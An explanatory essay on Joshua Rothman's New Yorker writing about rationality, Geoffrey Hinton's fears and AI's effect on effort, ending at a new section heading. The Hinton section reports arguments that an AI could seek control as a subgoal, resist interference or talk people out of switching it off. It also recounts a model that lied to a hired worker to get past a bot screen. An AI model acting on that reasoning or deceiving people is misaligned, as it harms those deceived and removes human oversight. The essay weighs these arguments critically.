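# Joshua Rothman's New Yorker essays on AI, thinking and Geoffrey Hinton's fears

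## Joshua Rothman's work and his 2021 essay on rationality

Joshua Rothman is an American journalist and a staff writer at *The New Yorker*, where he writes profiles of thinkers and a column on intellectual life, Open Questions. Since 2023 he has written a long profile of Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who did much to develop the technology behind today's AI, and several essays on what AI means for thought, effort and risk. He was finishing a doctorate in English at Harvard, with a dissertation on philosophy of mind in novels, when the 2008 financial crisis wiped out the academic job market. He went to *The Boston Globe*, where he wrote for the ideas section, and in 2012 to *The New Yorker*, according to Chip Scanlan, who annotated the Hinton profile with him for the website Nieman Storyboard. An early biographical note, the Carnegie Council's *Joshua D. Rothman*, also lists jobs teaching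 public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School and as the magazine's archive editor. He later became its ideas editor and then a staff writer, his title in the GoldLab Foundation's biography.

His essays on AI assume little technical knowledge, but a few terms recur. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns by changing the strengths of the connections. For example, a network given thousands of handwritten digits labeled with the right answers adjusts those strengths after its mistakes until it can tell a 7 from a 1. The numbers that record the strengths are called weights, and they hold what the network has learned. Programmers don't write them in, and even the people who built the network struggle to say what any one weight means. A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of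 text to predict the next word.

Alignment means making AI systems follow human commands and values. The usual definition of the problem, as in *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025), is a gap between what a system does and what its designers intended or its users expected. This includes ordinary failures, such as a chatbot inventing a fact, and the catastrophes Hinton worries about. Those catastrophes mostly involve superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

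### How he works

In *Joshua Rothman in conversation with Sophie Poole* (Poole, 2025), Rothman explains his method in full. He and Poole spoke in December 2024, when he had been writing the column weekly for about six months, and the magazine *November* published the interview in September 2025.

Rothman thinks an idea has force only inside a situation. His example is Nietzsche's eternal return, the thought that one's life will repeat forever exactly as it was. Explained without context, he says, it sounds "crazy or boring or bloodless or arbitrary", and readers need certain feelings and circumstances before it strikes them as powerful. So the essayist has to build the drama first. He learned this from two teachers at Harvard. Helen Vendler had students read a poem aloud with feeling and then explain why they had performed it that way. Philip Fisher made novels seem to take place in the student's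 own world, so that Kafka's *The Trial* became the familiar predicament of suspecting you are guilty and finding nobody who can tell you how not to be.

Rothman's columns run to roughly 2,000 words, and he wants each to read like an overheard conversation that arrives at an idea the reader could explain to somebody else. Some start from an old philosophical question, such as when effort becomes futile. Others start from a nuisance, as when a column on why it is so hard to pack a bag became one about predicting the future and knowing what you can endure. As a young journalist he relied on his scholarship for the right to speak, and he now cringes at those pieces. He would rather write so that every reader can follow, and he accepts that this fills his columns with sentences about what "we" think and do that plenty of readers could fairly reject.

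Writing profiles has also taught Rothman, he told Poole, that ideas don't necessarily compete with one another, because they may reflect different ways of being a person. When he writes about a thinker, he asks less whether the person is right than what type of person the ideas would suit. That seems a sensible way to approach a philosophy of life, but it works less well for a forecast. Whether Hinton is right to fear that AI systems will try to take control doesn't depend on what sort of man he is, so a reader who wants to know will need more than a profile of him.

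Rothman also wrote in his notes for Scanlan that the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom he profiled in 2017, is probably the writer who has most helped him explain science. He said he is always trying to emulate Dennett's "intuition pumps", which are thought experiments. In *An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, Dennett likens them to Aesop's fables, little stories with a moral that get the listener to pound the table and agree that it has to be that way.

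Dennett coined the phrase "intuition pump" as a put-down. As he told Brockman (1996), in *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"*, he first applied it to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise produce the right answers without understanding anything. Dennett replied that this was a story, not a proper argument. But he also thought that Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon were stories of the same kind, and that such stories were the real legacy of philosophy despite their flawed logic. To check them, he borrowed the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's advice to "twiddle all the knobs", which means changing details of the story to see whether the conclusion still holds. Dennett calls a story that works only if the audience overlooks something a boom crutch, because it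 explodes in the user's face.

Rothman evidently gives his own metaphors the same treatment, which they deserve. To explain in the Hinton profile how a neural network corrects its errors, he tried a presidential election and a corporate bureaucracy before settling on a nightmarish court that punishes its jurors for wrong verdicts. He told Scanlan he preferred the court partly because it shows that humans decide what the machine must count as correct. The election or the bureaucracy might have given readers a different intuition about the same mathematics.

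### "Why Is It So Hard to Be Rational?"

Rothman published this essay in The New Yorker in August 2021, two years before the Hinton profile. Its argument doesn't involve AI. As is his method, Rothman begins with a person, in this case a college friend he calls "Greg", whom he describes as the most rational person he knows. As a student, Rothman once got upset at the idea that hospital administrators should consider costs. Greg pointed out that Rothman's father was a doctor. Although it had felt to Rothman just like thinking, he had started from a gut conclusion and looked for reasons to support it, a habit psychologists call motivated reasoning.

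Greg keeps track of what he knows, how well he knows it, and what he doesn't know, and Rothman wants to be able to do the same. The harder skill is revising those judgments as news comes in, since some news should change them a great deal and most should hardly change them at all.

The rationalists are a loose, largely online movement whose members try to reason better by tracking uncertainty and correcting for bias. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* follows the usual account in tracing their writing to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about cognitive biases, from which Eliezer Yudkowsky spun off the forum LessWrong in 2009. Scott Alexander, an early member, recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that by about 2012 many of the others had drifted away, some to work on AI and others into effective altruism, a movement to make charity more effective. They left partly out of disappointment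 that learning that biases existed had not made anyone much better at avoiding them. A few stayed and founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran dozens of workshops over about a decade to find out what did help.

Julia Galef, a co-founder of the center, put what she had learned into *The Scout Mindset*, one of the books behind Rothman's essay. She contrasts soldiers, who treat an inquiry as a battle and defend a side, with scouts, who may hope that the enemy is weak but still have to report what is there. As a student, Rothman was a soldier on the subject of hospital costs. Galef recommends that people in that state imagine the same situation with different details. For example, a Republican inclined to excuse a politician in a scandal should imagine a Democrat doing the same thing and notice whether they would still excuse it. She also recommends holding beliefs as probabilities,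 because going from 90 percent sure to 70 percent sure only updates an estimate, which hurts less than giving up a position.

How far an estimate should move is a question with a mathematical answer, named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister. Rothman takes his worked example from medicine, a textbook case that Steven Pinker also uses in *Rationality*, the other main book behind the essay. One percent of women in a population have breast cancer. A test catches 90 percent of the cancers, and it also wrongly flags 9 percent of the women who are healthy. A woman tests positive. What is the chance that she has cancer? Many doctors say about 90 percent. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a true positive by the probability of any positive at all:

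(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.09

The answer is about 9 percent, which is easier to see by counting people than by using percentages. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 who are healthy, about 89 also test positive. In total, about 98 women test positive, and 9 of them have cancer.

The test is useful, since a positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by ten (0.90 divided by 0.09). But the odds started at 1 to 99, so they rise only to 10 to 99, or about a 9 percent chance. We can see how much the starting odds matter by turning one of Dennett's knobs, the share of women who have cancer. If it were 10 percent and the test stayed the same, 90 of the 1,000 women would be true positives and 81 would be false positives, so a positive result would mean a 53 percent chance of cancer. The doctors who say 90 percent are ignoring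 what they already knew about how common the cancer is.

Rothman's other example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when an early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Petrov had probably never heard of Bayes, but he weighed the alarm against how unlikely an attack was on any given night and how odd a first strike with only five missiles would be. He correctly judged the alarm false.

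The idea that people can reason this way without instruction is close to Pinker's theme. *Why doesn't rationality seem to matter anymore?* (Pinker, 2021), an excerpt from his book, describes how the San hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari infer an animal's species from the shape of its tracks, distrust their first impressions, and let any upstart challenge an elder's conjecture. When one tracker thought that the lark's song dried out the soil, others explained that the sun dries it and the bird only signals the season. For Pinker, then, rationality is a set of tools that all humans inherit, and the puzzle is why people so often don't use them. Sometimes the brain fails, sometimes people are pursuing a different goal from the one the textbook assumes, and sometimes the problem has reached them in a misleading format.

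There is good evidence that the format of a statistical problem affects whether people can solve it. Among 160 gynecologists given the mammogram problem in percentages, 21 percent solved it. After they had learned to translate percentages into counts of people, 87 percent did, according to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, a paper written against the view that people are generally incapable of Bayesian reasoning. In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023) gave 577 medical students one problem in percentages and another in counts. About a third solved the first and 68 percent the second. An hour's training raised the figures to 64 and 89 percent. The two problems also differed in content (one was about poisonous mushrooms, the other about a choir), so the choir problem may have been easier regardless of format. Still, gains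 this large after an hour suggest that bad presentation is a good part of the answer to the question in Rothman's title.

It can't be the whole answer, because a table of counts would not have helped the young Rothman with hospital costs. He wanted to win and wasn't confused about a number. Galef's remedy is largely emotional. She argues that people who get used to the idea that being wrong is bearable feel less urge to deny it. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander draws a discouraging conclusion from this: training in rationality may require becoming a better person, which nobody knows how to teach in a workshop.

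Rothman's conclusion, that rationality is "necessary, but not sufficient," is modest too. He writes that being rational sounds simple, because it means knowing things, wanting things, and using what you know to get what you want. But people have to work with probabilities, can't know enough alone, and must act before they are certain, often together with others.

### Two readers

In *Long article on rationality*, the economist and blogger Arnold Kling wrote of Rothman's essay that he was "pleasantly surprised to find that it is not a hit piece". He did not elaborate, and he is a sympathetic reader, since the essay quotes one of his blog posts. One of his commenters was less pleased, and read Rothman's reference to a "nihilist populism that sees all forms of public rationality as suspect" as a swipe at people who might have particular reasons for doubt.

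Rothman observes that talking like a rationalist doesn't make you one. He sympathizes with the economist Tyler Cowen's view that the movement's outlook is extremely culturally specific. Rothman adds that the culture is more or less that of "winning arguments in Web forums."

Alan Jacobs, who wrote *How to Think*, found these criticisms useful and went further. In *thinking and rationality*, which he wrote as ayjay, he objects that rationalists cut away bias, emotion and subjectivity and expect reason to remain, while he proceeds by inclusion. He compares their approach to what the philosopher Charles Taylor calls subtraction stories, in which removing religion from the human mind leaves pure Reason. Jacobs replies that removing bad things does not guarantee that good things are left. He says that some of his prejudices are true and some of his feelings lead him in the right direction, and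 he would rather find out which ones, and why.

The objection fits the movement's vocabulary, since a founding blog was named Overcoming Bias. It also fits Greg's rebuke, which was a kind of excision because he told Rothman to discount an argument based on its source. But it fits the Bayesian part of the essay badly. The 1 percent in the mammogram problem is literally a prejudice, a judgment made before the evidence arrives, and the doctors go wrong by ignoring it. Petrov got the right answer by keeping his. Galef wants people to manage their feelings about being wrong, which is different from cutting feeling out. Still, Bayes' rule specifies how far to move from a starting point, not where to start. In the clinic, the starting point is a count of cases. When it is a moral conviction or a hunch about a friend, somebody has to decide whether to trust it, so Jacobs's question about which prejudices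 deserve trust remains open.

Jacobs also finds the ending odd. Rothman says that we must rely on others, then writes that thinking straight is just part of the work. Jacobs asks whether relying on reliable people isn't itself a way of thinking straight. He is surely right, since I would not be a rational patient if I insisted on reading my own scans.

The closing paragraph is compatible with that, however. Rothman lists relying on others among the things that require rationality. But one person's rationality cannot supply those other people, who have to "care enough to know."

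## The 2023 profile of Geoffrey Hinton

Rothman's essay on rationality ended with our need for other people who care enough to know. Two years later, many readers had to decide how far to rely on Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 at seventy-five and began telling interviewers that AI might threaten the human species. Few of the people who heard him could check his reasoning. "Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built", which Rothman published in The New Yorker that November, lays out that reasoning in about 10,000 words so that readers can follow it.

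Rothman prepared by buying a deep learning textbook, but he couldn't read the notation, so he took an online course in linear algebra. Then he spent four nights with Hinton on Hinton's two-acre island in Ontario's Georgian Bay. He told Scanlan that he had wanted from the start to combine the science with Hinton's life, and that the island was almost a stand-in for Hinton's personality. Scanlan asked whether the warning about AI taking over was the story's central point. Rothman said it was one reason to publish, but that the piece was really about whether artificial intelligence "is actually a kind of real intelligence".

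Rothman interviewed about a dozen other people but quoted only a few, to keep the reader's attention on Hinton. This improves the portrait but leaves less room for debate about Hinton's fears. Yann LeCun, a former student of Hinton's who ran AI research at Meta at the time, is the only named person who argues against those fears, and he gets a few sentences.

### How a network learns

Hinton's favorite invention was the Boltzmann machine, a network he designed with Terrence Sejnowski in the early 1980s. It learned by comparing real examples with ones it had generated, without being told whether it was right. "If I was God, I'd make it true," Hinton said of the idea that brains work this way. But randomness overwhelmed large Boltzmann machines, and backpropagation became the dominant method. Several researchers had explored backpropagation since the 1960s, and Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald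 Williams applied it to layered networks in a three-page paper in 1986.

Rothman explains backpropagation by describing a Kafkaesque court. A jury reaches a verdict, and the judge tells the jurors they were wrong. They work out that three of them did the most to mislead the group. Those three ask which parents, teachers and pundits misinformed them, and those people trace their own influences in turn. Once everyone knows who misled whom and how much, they all listen a little less to their bad influences and a little more to their good ones before the next case begins.

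We can do the same thing with numbers in a network of three units in a row, where each connection multiplies the signal by its weight. Suppose the input is 1 and the weights are 0.5 and 2. The middle unit receives 0.5 and the output is 1, but the right answer is 2. A common measure of the error, called the loss, is half the square of the difference, here 0.5.

To assign blame, start at the output and ask how the loss would respond to a small change. It changes at a rate equal to the output minus the target, which is −1, so raising the output would reduce the loss. The second weight affects the output in proportion to the signal reaching it, so its share is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The first weight acts on the output only through the second, so its share is −1 × 2 × 1 = −2. With a step size of 0.1, each weight moves against its share of the blame:

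first weight: 0.5 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7

second weight: 2 − 0.1 × (−0.5) = 2.05

new output: 1 × 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435

The loss has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.16. The first weight moved four times as far as the second because changing it had four times as much effect. Large networks repeat this for billions of weights over vast numbers of examples. The court analogy illustrates how blame travels backward, but it suggests that somebody must have been a bad influence, whereas both connections in this example were too weak and were strengthened.

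The person running this network chose the target and the step size, but not the value 0.7. Rothman illustrates this with Hinton felling a cedar on the island, where Hinton made the cuts and gravity brought the tree down. Hinton finds backpropagation unsatisfying, partly because a brain can't go back through its own processing to check it. "Unfortunately, it just works better," he said, though it needs enough computing power to work. If a program had been running on a fast research computer since 1985, he estimated, the fastest systems of 2023 could reach the same point in less than a second.

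### Hinton's argument

Skeptics call large language models glorified autocomplete. Hinton accepts the description but thinks the skeptics haven't considered what very good autocomplete requires. He told Rothman that understanding what people are saying is "the only way" to predict the next word really well. He had been astonished by ChatGPT's attempts to explain a joke he wrote in reply to an interview request from someone at Fox News, "Fox News is an oxy moron". ChatGPT first answered that the line implied Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it answered that the line implied Fox News was addictive, like OxyContin.

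He also showed Rothman a dead dragonfly he had caught just after it climbed out of its larva. The larva stood for the human writing that goes into a model and the dragonfly for the system that comes out. He said that our bodies are made from bits of other animals, but that it would be very misleading to describe us that way. He prefers to call a model's false answers "confabulation" rather than hallucinations, because human memory makes things up too. His example was John Dean, Richard Nixon's White House counsel, who described conversations about Watergate before he knew that tapes of them existed. Dean mixed up who had said what but got the gist right. Hinton sees people as "analogy machines" with a little reasoning on top to catch the bad analogies.

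"The only way" is too strong, because a network can also predict its training text by memorizing it, a failure Rothman describes as overfitting. Evidence of understanding therefore has to come from text the network hasn't seen. The joke is decent evidence, although ChatGPT needed a hint to get it. The comparison with Dean is weaker evidence, because Dean had been in the room, and two minds can make similar mistakes for different reasons.

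Much also depends on what "understand" means. Hinton gave his definition in *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), an interview on the One Decision podcast. He said that each word calls up a large set of features, and the words in a sentence adjust one another's features until they all fit. When you read "she scrummed him with the frying pan", you guess at once that she hit him, although you have never met the verb. By this definition, large language models understand. Somebody who thinks that understanding also requires living among the things words refer to will reject it.

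The fear can be justified whichever side of that disagreement is right. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a radio program that featured Rothman's recorded interview, Hinton said that a chess computer has no ego inside it thinking "I want to win", but its wiring makes it try to win. It will beat you whether or not it understands chess in some richer sense. The danger depends on what AI systems can do and what they aim at, so it can be real even if the question at the center of Rothman's profile stays open.

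Hinton next considers how much they might be able to do. Suppose two copies of the little network above start with the same weights, and only one sees the example. It can send its weight changes, +0.2 and +0.05, to the second copy, which adds them to its own weights and now also gives 1.435 without having seen the example. Ten thousand copies can learn ten thousand different things and pool them this way. People can't share knowledge like this because no two brains have the same wiring. Rothman said on the radio that for him to share what he knows, he has to write a 10,000-word article and you have to stay awake while you read it.

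During his last years at Google, Hinton worked on the opposite design, which he called mortal computing. The weights would be physical properties of a chip, so nobody could copy them and each machine would "have to go to school". In exchange, a system might run on thirty watts instead of a megawatt. When a chip failed, its weights would be lost, but some of its knowledge could first be passed to another machine by distillation, a method Hinton helped devise. In distillation, one network learns to imitate another's answers, including the probabilities it gives to alternative answers. This works between networks with different internal structures, as teaching does between people, but it is slower than copying. I think this is the soundest part of his case because it explains how digital systems could overtake us, though it doesn't explain why they would want to.

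Hinton traces an AI system's motive for taking control to subgoals. Anyone who wants to fly from Britain to America acquires the subgoal of getting to an airport. An effective AI system must also be able to set subgoals, and Hinton says that one of them, getting more control, "helps with almost all goals". A system that doesn't crave power could still seek control if it noticed that people might interfere. Hinton says that nobody knows how to prevent a system from ever wanting to take control, and that this is a research question.

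The argument depends mostly on this premise, which has a gap. Control could be useful for a goal without seizing it being the best plan. A traveler would find it useful to own the airline but buys a ticket, because taking over an airline is hard and people would resist. The previous step closes the gap. Resistance might do little to stop a system much more capable than we are, so seizing control might make sense for it even though it doesn't for the traveler. The argument is therefore much stronger for superintelligence than for ChatGPT.

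There is some small-scale evidence of the mechanism. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, describes an early test in which a model had to hire a person online to solve a puzzle that screens out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, though nobody had told it to lie. Deceiving the worker was a subgoal, but it served a single task, which is far from a general drive for control.

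Hinton also worries about people who give AI bad goals on purpose, such as Vladimir Putin with an autonomous weapon, and he thinks governments should outlaw such weapons. His other worry is that nobody will stop developing AI. When Rothman asked him, "Why don't we just unplug it?", Hinton didn't find the question unreasonable, and said that we might also have been better off without fossil fuels. But he thinks AI is too useful in medicine and war for people to give it up, and that countries will compete over it. He had declined to sign a petition for a six-month pause because he thought China would not observe one. His prediction that nobody will stop is a political forecast, and knowing how networks learn gives him no special authority on it.

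### LeCun's reply and the spiders

LeCun told Rothman that he wasn't scared. He thought it would be relatively easy to design AI systems whose objectives align with ours. He saw no link between intelligence and the desire to dominate, which he attributed to testosterone.

Rothman answers by remembering the spiders at the cottage, which had no wish to dominate either, yet covered Hinton's windows with webs. Ant colonies don't "want" anything, but they still cross rivers and wipe out huge numbers of rivals. Rothman concludes that either man could be right.

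The comparison answers half of LeCun's point. If creatures can spread and kill without any lust for power, then a lack of testosterone doesn't make a machine safe. But spiders and ants expand because evolution favored ancestors that did, and LeCun could reply that an engineer would leave out exactly this kind of drive. Replacing the spider with a silkworm, the kind of change in detail that Dennett recommends, gives a different result. Silkworms have been shaped by thousands of years of human breeding, and they don't take over the window, since the adult moth can't even fly. Rothman's example therefore doesn't weaken LeCun's other claim, that good objectives are easy to design.

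Hinton has the better reply. His argument requires only a goal and the ability to plan, not an evolved drive, and a spider doesn't plan how to reach more windows. It may matter that Rothman included the webs for another purpose. He told Scanlan that they had become a metaphor for how AI might grow to cover the world, and that he tried them in several places in the piece before finding the right one. The webs can make a reader uneasy, but they are weaker evidence than they seem.

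### Cancer, Eden and a snake

Between the technical passages, Rothman describes the deaths of Hinton's second and third wives. Rosalind, his second wife and a molecular biologist, developed ovarian cancer and trusted homeopathy to treat it. She at first refused surgery, then refused chemotherapy, and remained convinced that she would recover. She died in 1994, leaving Hinton with two small children. His third wife, Jackie, learned that she had pancreatic cancer and perhaps a year or two to live. She and Hinton studied the statistics and chose chemotherapy. She lived about three more years and died in 2018.

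Hinton said he wanted Rothman to know about them partly because they were relevant to AI. "There's denial, and there's stoicism," he said. He argued that everybody's first reaction to AI is that we have to stop it, just as everybody's first reaction to cancer is to ask how to cut it out, but sometimes cutting it out is a fantasy. He thought we should instead ask how to make AI less awful for humanity than it might be.

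The passage is moving, but it supports Hinton's conclusion less well than it seems to. In his own story, the person in denial refused surgery, while the realist accepted a harsh treatment that could not cure her but gave her more time. The equivalent for AI would be slowing it down. AI also differs from a tumor because people choose to keep building it. When David Remnick, the magazine's editor, said on the radio that Hinton's position sounded fatalistic, Rothman replied that Hinton's own word would be "stoic", but stoicism is a virtue only if AI really can't be stopped.

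On the boat back to the marina, Rothman runs through the stories people tell about AI. In the Copernican one, thinking machines show that the human mind isn't special. In the Promethean one, we have stolen fire and may get burned. He leans toward the story of Eden, in which we have taken the forbidden apple by learning how knowledge works and now risk exile. "But who would choose not to know how knowing works?" he asks. Then Hinton emerges from the bushes with a garter snake for his partner, Rosemary, and says he has come bearing gifts.

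Rothman told Scanlan that such metaphors are hard to resist, and that he named them so readers could engage with them "out in the light". He hoped that naming Eden would make the snake's symbolism more obvious and a little tongue-in-cheek. This is an honest way to use a myth, but in the Eden story the apple has already been eaten. The story therefore fits the views of people who want to stop less well than it fits Hinton's view that it is too late.

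Rothman gives his own verdict only on the radio, where he told Remnick, "I think it's worth it." He reasoned that people are smart, and that if we can build AI, we can hopefully control it in some way. His account of backpropagation gives reason to doubt that, because people built the procedure but did not choose the weights it found.

### What has changed since

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and his warnings have become more urgent. In 2023 he answered a question about regret by sending a link to Édith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien". By October 2026 he had admitted that he regretted his life's work to some extent, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026).

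Hinton has been quoted giving different estimates of the risk. The headline on that interview has him putting the chance that AI will destroy us at 1 percent. Days earlier, Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, reported his better-known figure, a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called that figure "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. Huang is right that, unlike with the mammograms, no count of cases supports the estimate. But few people would board the bus at 1 percent either, so Hinton's case for precaution holds at either figure.

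In 2023 Hinton told Rothman that he didn't know what to do, but he has since also proposed a remedy. On the 2025 podcast he compared humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who must be sure it won't want to kill anyone when it grows up. An off switch wouldn't be enough, because a superintelligent system could talk the people in charge out of using it. He said the only hope was to make AI benevolent, perhaps by training it on good behavior, much as parents set an example for a child. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 he was calling for "maternal instincts" in AI. He was also ranking AI as the third great intellectual revolution after Copernicus and Darwin, which is the first of Rothman's stories.

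This brings him closer to LeCun than their reputations suggest. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton said "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things, speaking in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto. LeCun had said much the same about intelligence and wanting to dominate. Both men think that a system's goals don't follow from its intelligence, and both would like to give it good ones. LeCun expected this to be relatively easy, but Hinton says nobody knows how. LeCun, who has since left Meta to start a company, has also argued that researchers understand their models well enough to avoid dark surprises. Wright answers with a list of abilities that surprised the people who built the models, such as working out what somebody else is thinking, and that record favors Hinton.

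Even if a benevolent AI spared humans, it might not leave them in charge. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, recounts how in September 2026 Hinton imagined an AI system asked to reduce carbon dioxide. He said a moderately intelligent system might get rid of people, while a really smart one would realize that this wasn't what they had meant. But he added that a system much smarter than us would often take control anyway, to get things done.

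LeCun's other remarks to Rothman were about the physical world. A teenager learns to drive in twenty hours, he said, while self-driving cars needed a map of the whole city, hundreds of engineers and hundreds of thousands of hours of training. The engineering worked, and Waymo now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. But its cars still rely on detailed maps made in advance. LeCun was talking about how quickly machines learn, and a service that took years to build doesn't show that they learn to drive as fast as a teenager.

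Hinton's views have changed most on what governments should do. He still says AI development won't stop. But in an October 2026 interview summarized in 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he argued that companies should have to prove a frontier system is safe before releasing it, as drugmakers must. He also argued that there may be only a year or two left to prepare. That month, he and about 400 scientists signed an open letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

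At the Toronto lectures, Hinton gave the stage to Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano as saying that if development continues as fast as possible, an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". Christiano hopes governments will slam on the brakes. Hinton had said in September that regulation should work like a steering wheel, not like brakes. By late November, Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, placed Hinton firmly among those who want to slow AI down quickly.

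## Essays on effort, culture and human worth, 2024 and 2025

In 2024 and 2025, while Hinton was warning that machines might take control, Rothman published four essays about the control people choose to give up when they have a chatbot draft a speech or summarize a book.

"In the Age of A.I., What Makes People Unique?", from August 2024, is about what remains valuable in being human once machines do clever things. Being unique to people doesn't make an activity valuable. Only people stand in line for passports, for example, but nobody values doing it. Chess has not been unique to people since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, yet people still play because they want to play it themselves. A skill's worth to an employer is a different matter, since it does depend on who or what else can supply it. If the value of chess is in playing it, a player loses that value only if she stops.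 Rothman's essay the following spring is about why people might stop doing things that machines can do.

### "Why Even Try if You Have A.I.?"

Rothman begins by observing that life is mostly repetitive. We wake, eat, work and sleep, and a day can feel like an unsatisfying circle. He thinks repetition becomes more satisfying when it includes variation. Somebody who tries a thing, fails and tries it a little differently is repeating it but ends up in a different place. He borrows an image from Vladimir Nabokov's memoir *Speak, Memory*: "The spiral is a spiritualized circle." People are drawn to activities they can get better at because they want to change, and this helps them feel that they are living their lives instead of going through the motions.

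AI can spare us repeated attempts at a task. Suppose a woman has to give a speech at her brother's wedding. On her own, she might write four bad drafts before a decent one. A chatbot can give her a decent one in a minute, but she then misses four chances to work out what she thinks of her brother.

Rothman writes flatly that artificial intelligence "thinks". It also promises to do our thinking for us. We already have to remind ourselves to put down our phones, go outside and see friends, and he expects we may soon have to remind ourselves to think. He warns that if we aren't careful, "our minds will do less as computers do more", and we will be diminished. He presents this as a choice between being the pilot of your life and a passenger in it.

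The claim that AI thinks is in line with Hinton's view that language models understand. Many people reject it, including Peter Biles, who insists in Mind Matters' *The State of Reading in an AI World* (2025) that AI can't think or feel. Rothman's warning doesn't depend on the claim, because the machine only has to do work that the person would otherwise have done. A driver who always follows a car's navigation system may never learn the way across town, even though hardly anyone believes that the system thinks.

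The inference that minds will do less because computers do more is weaker. It would follow if the amount of thinking were fixed, but the sister who saves an evening on her speech can use it for something harder, or for television. The passenger metaphor also changes when you vary its details, as Dennett recommends. A taxi passenger still picks the destination. An airline pilot uses the autopilot for most of the flight, but nobody calls her a passenger, because she watches the instruments and could fly the plane by hand. Researchers can test whether people who hand over mental work keep the ability to do it themselves.

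### Taking the help away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through fifteen fraction problems. Some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had been given the solutions in advance, so they could get each one by typing "answer?". After twelve problems the assistant disappeared without warning. On the last three, the people who had used a sidebar assistant solved 57 percent and skipped 20 percent, while those who had never had one solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. The skips matter most for Rothman's argument because wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping a problem meant not trying.

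Part of the gap came from how the researchers screened participants. They had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying from the assistant. This removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group. The team repeated the experiment with 667 people and screened them on three easy problems before the assistant appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank from seventeen points to six, and the difference in skipping, 10 percent in the AI group against 7 percent in the control group, could have been chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, both effects came back. People who had lost the assistant solved 76 percent of the questions and skipped 8 percent, while the control group solved 89 percent and skipped 1 percent.

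In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group's 77. People who left the assistant alone solved 89 percent, although they and the control group had both done the work themselves. The people who declined help were probably different from the start, in ways that three easy problems didn't reveal. The same may be true of those who copied, so the results don't establish that copying caused the lower scores or that hints are harmless.

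These effects followed about ten minutes of help, and nobody retested the participants later. People don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes, so the AI group missed out on practice and perhaps lost patience. That is close to what Rothman fears, on a very small scale. There is a little evidence of longer-lasting effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial with 120 people in which those who had studied with unrestricted chatbot access scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days afterward.

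Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Some students could use any AI tool, and the rest were forbidden to use one. On an unaided test right afterward, the students with access scored an average of 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote somewhat better essays without help. The students with access reported spending less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, and they enjoyed the work more.

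Most of the AI users had asked for explanations, while 9 percent, probably about seven people, had the AI write the essay for them. Those students' essays got higher ratings that day, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they had to write unaided. This fits Rothman's argument, though the group was small and the students had chosen their own method.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines do. People have little reason to do anything but copy when a sidebar gives them the answers to fraction problems, but they have a reason to ask questions when they face a test on an unfamiliar subject. A 2025 trial that Fan summarizes varied the kind of help students got. About a thousand high-school students practiced mathematics with GPT-4, with a version of it that offered hints instead of solutions, or without AI. The plain version raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered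 scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17 percent. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127 percent and did no detectable harm on the exam. Because the researchers assigned the versions, differences between students can't easily explain the result.

Handing over mental effort can leave people less able, at least when they hand over the thing they are supposed to be learning. Fan concludes that nobody has the evidence to say whether AI is eroding skills across populations. The studies that measure learning are small, and the companies' records of millions of conversations don't show what anybody learned. Test scores also don't measure the feeling of living your own life, which is half of what Rothman wants to protect. The higher enjoyment among Contractor and Reyes's students counts slightly against him on that point.

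### The case for delegating

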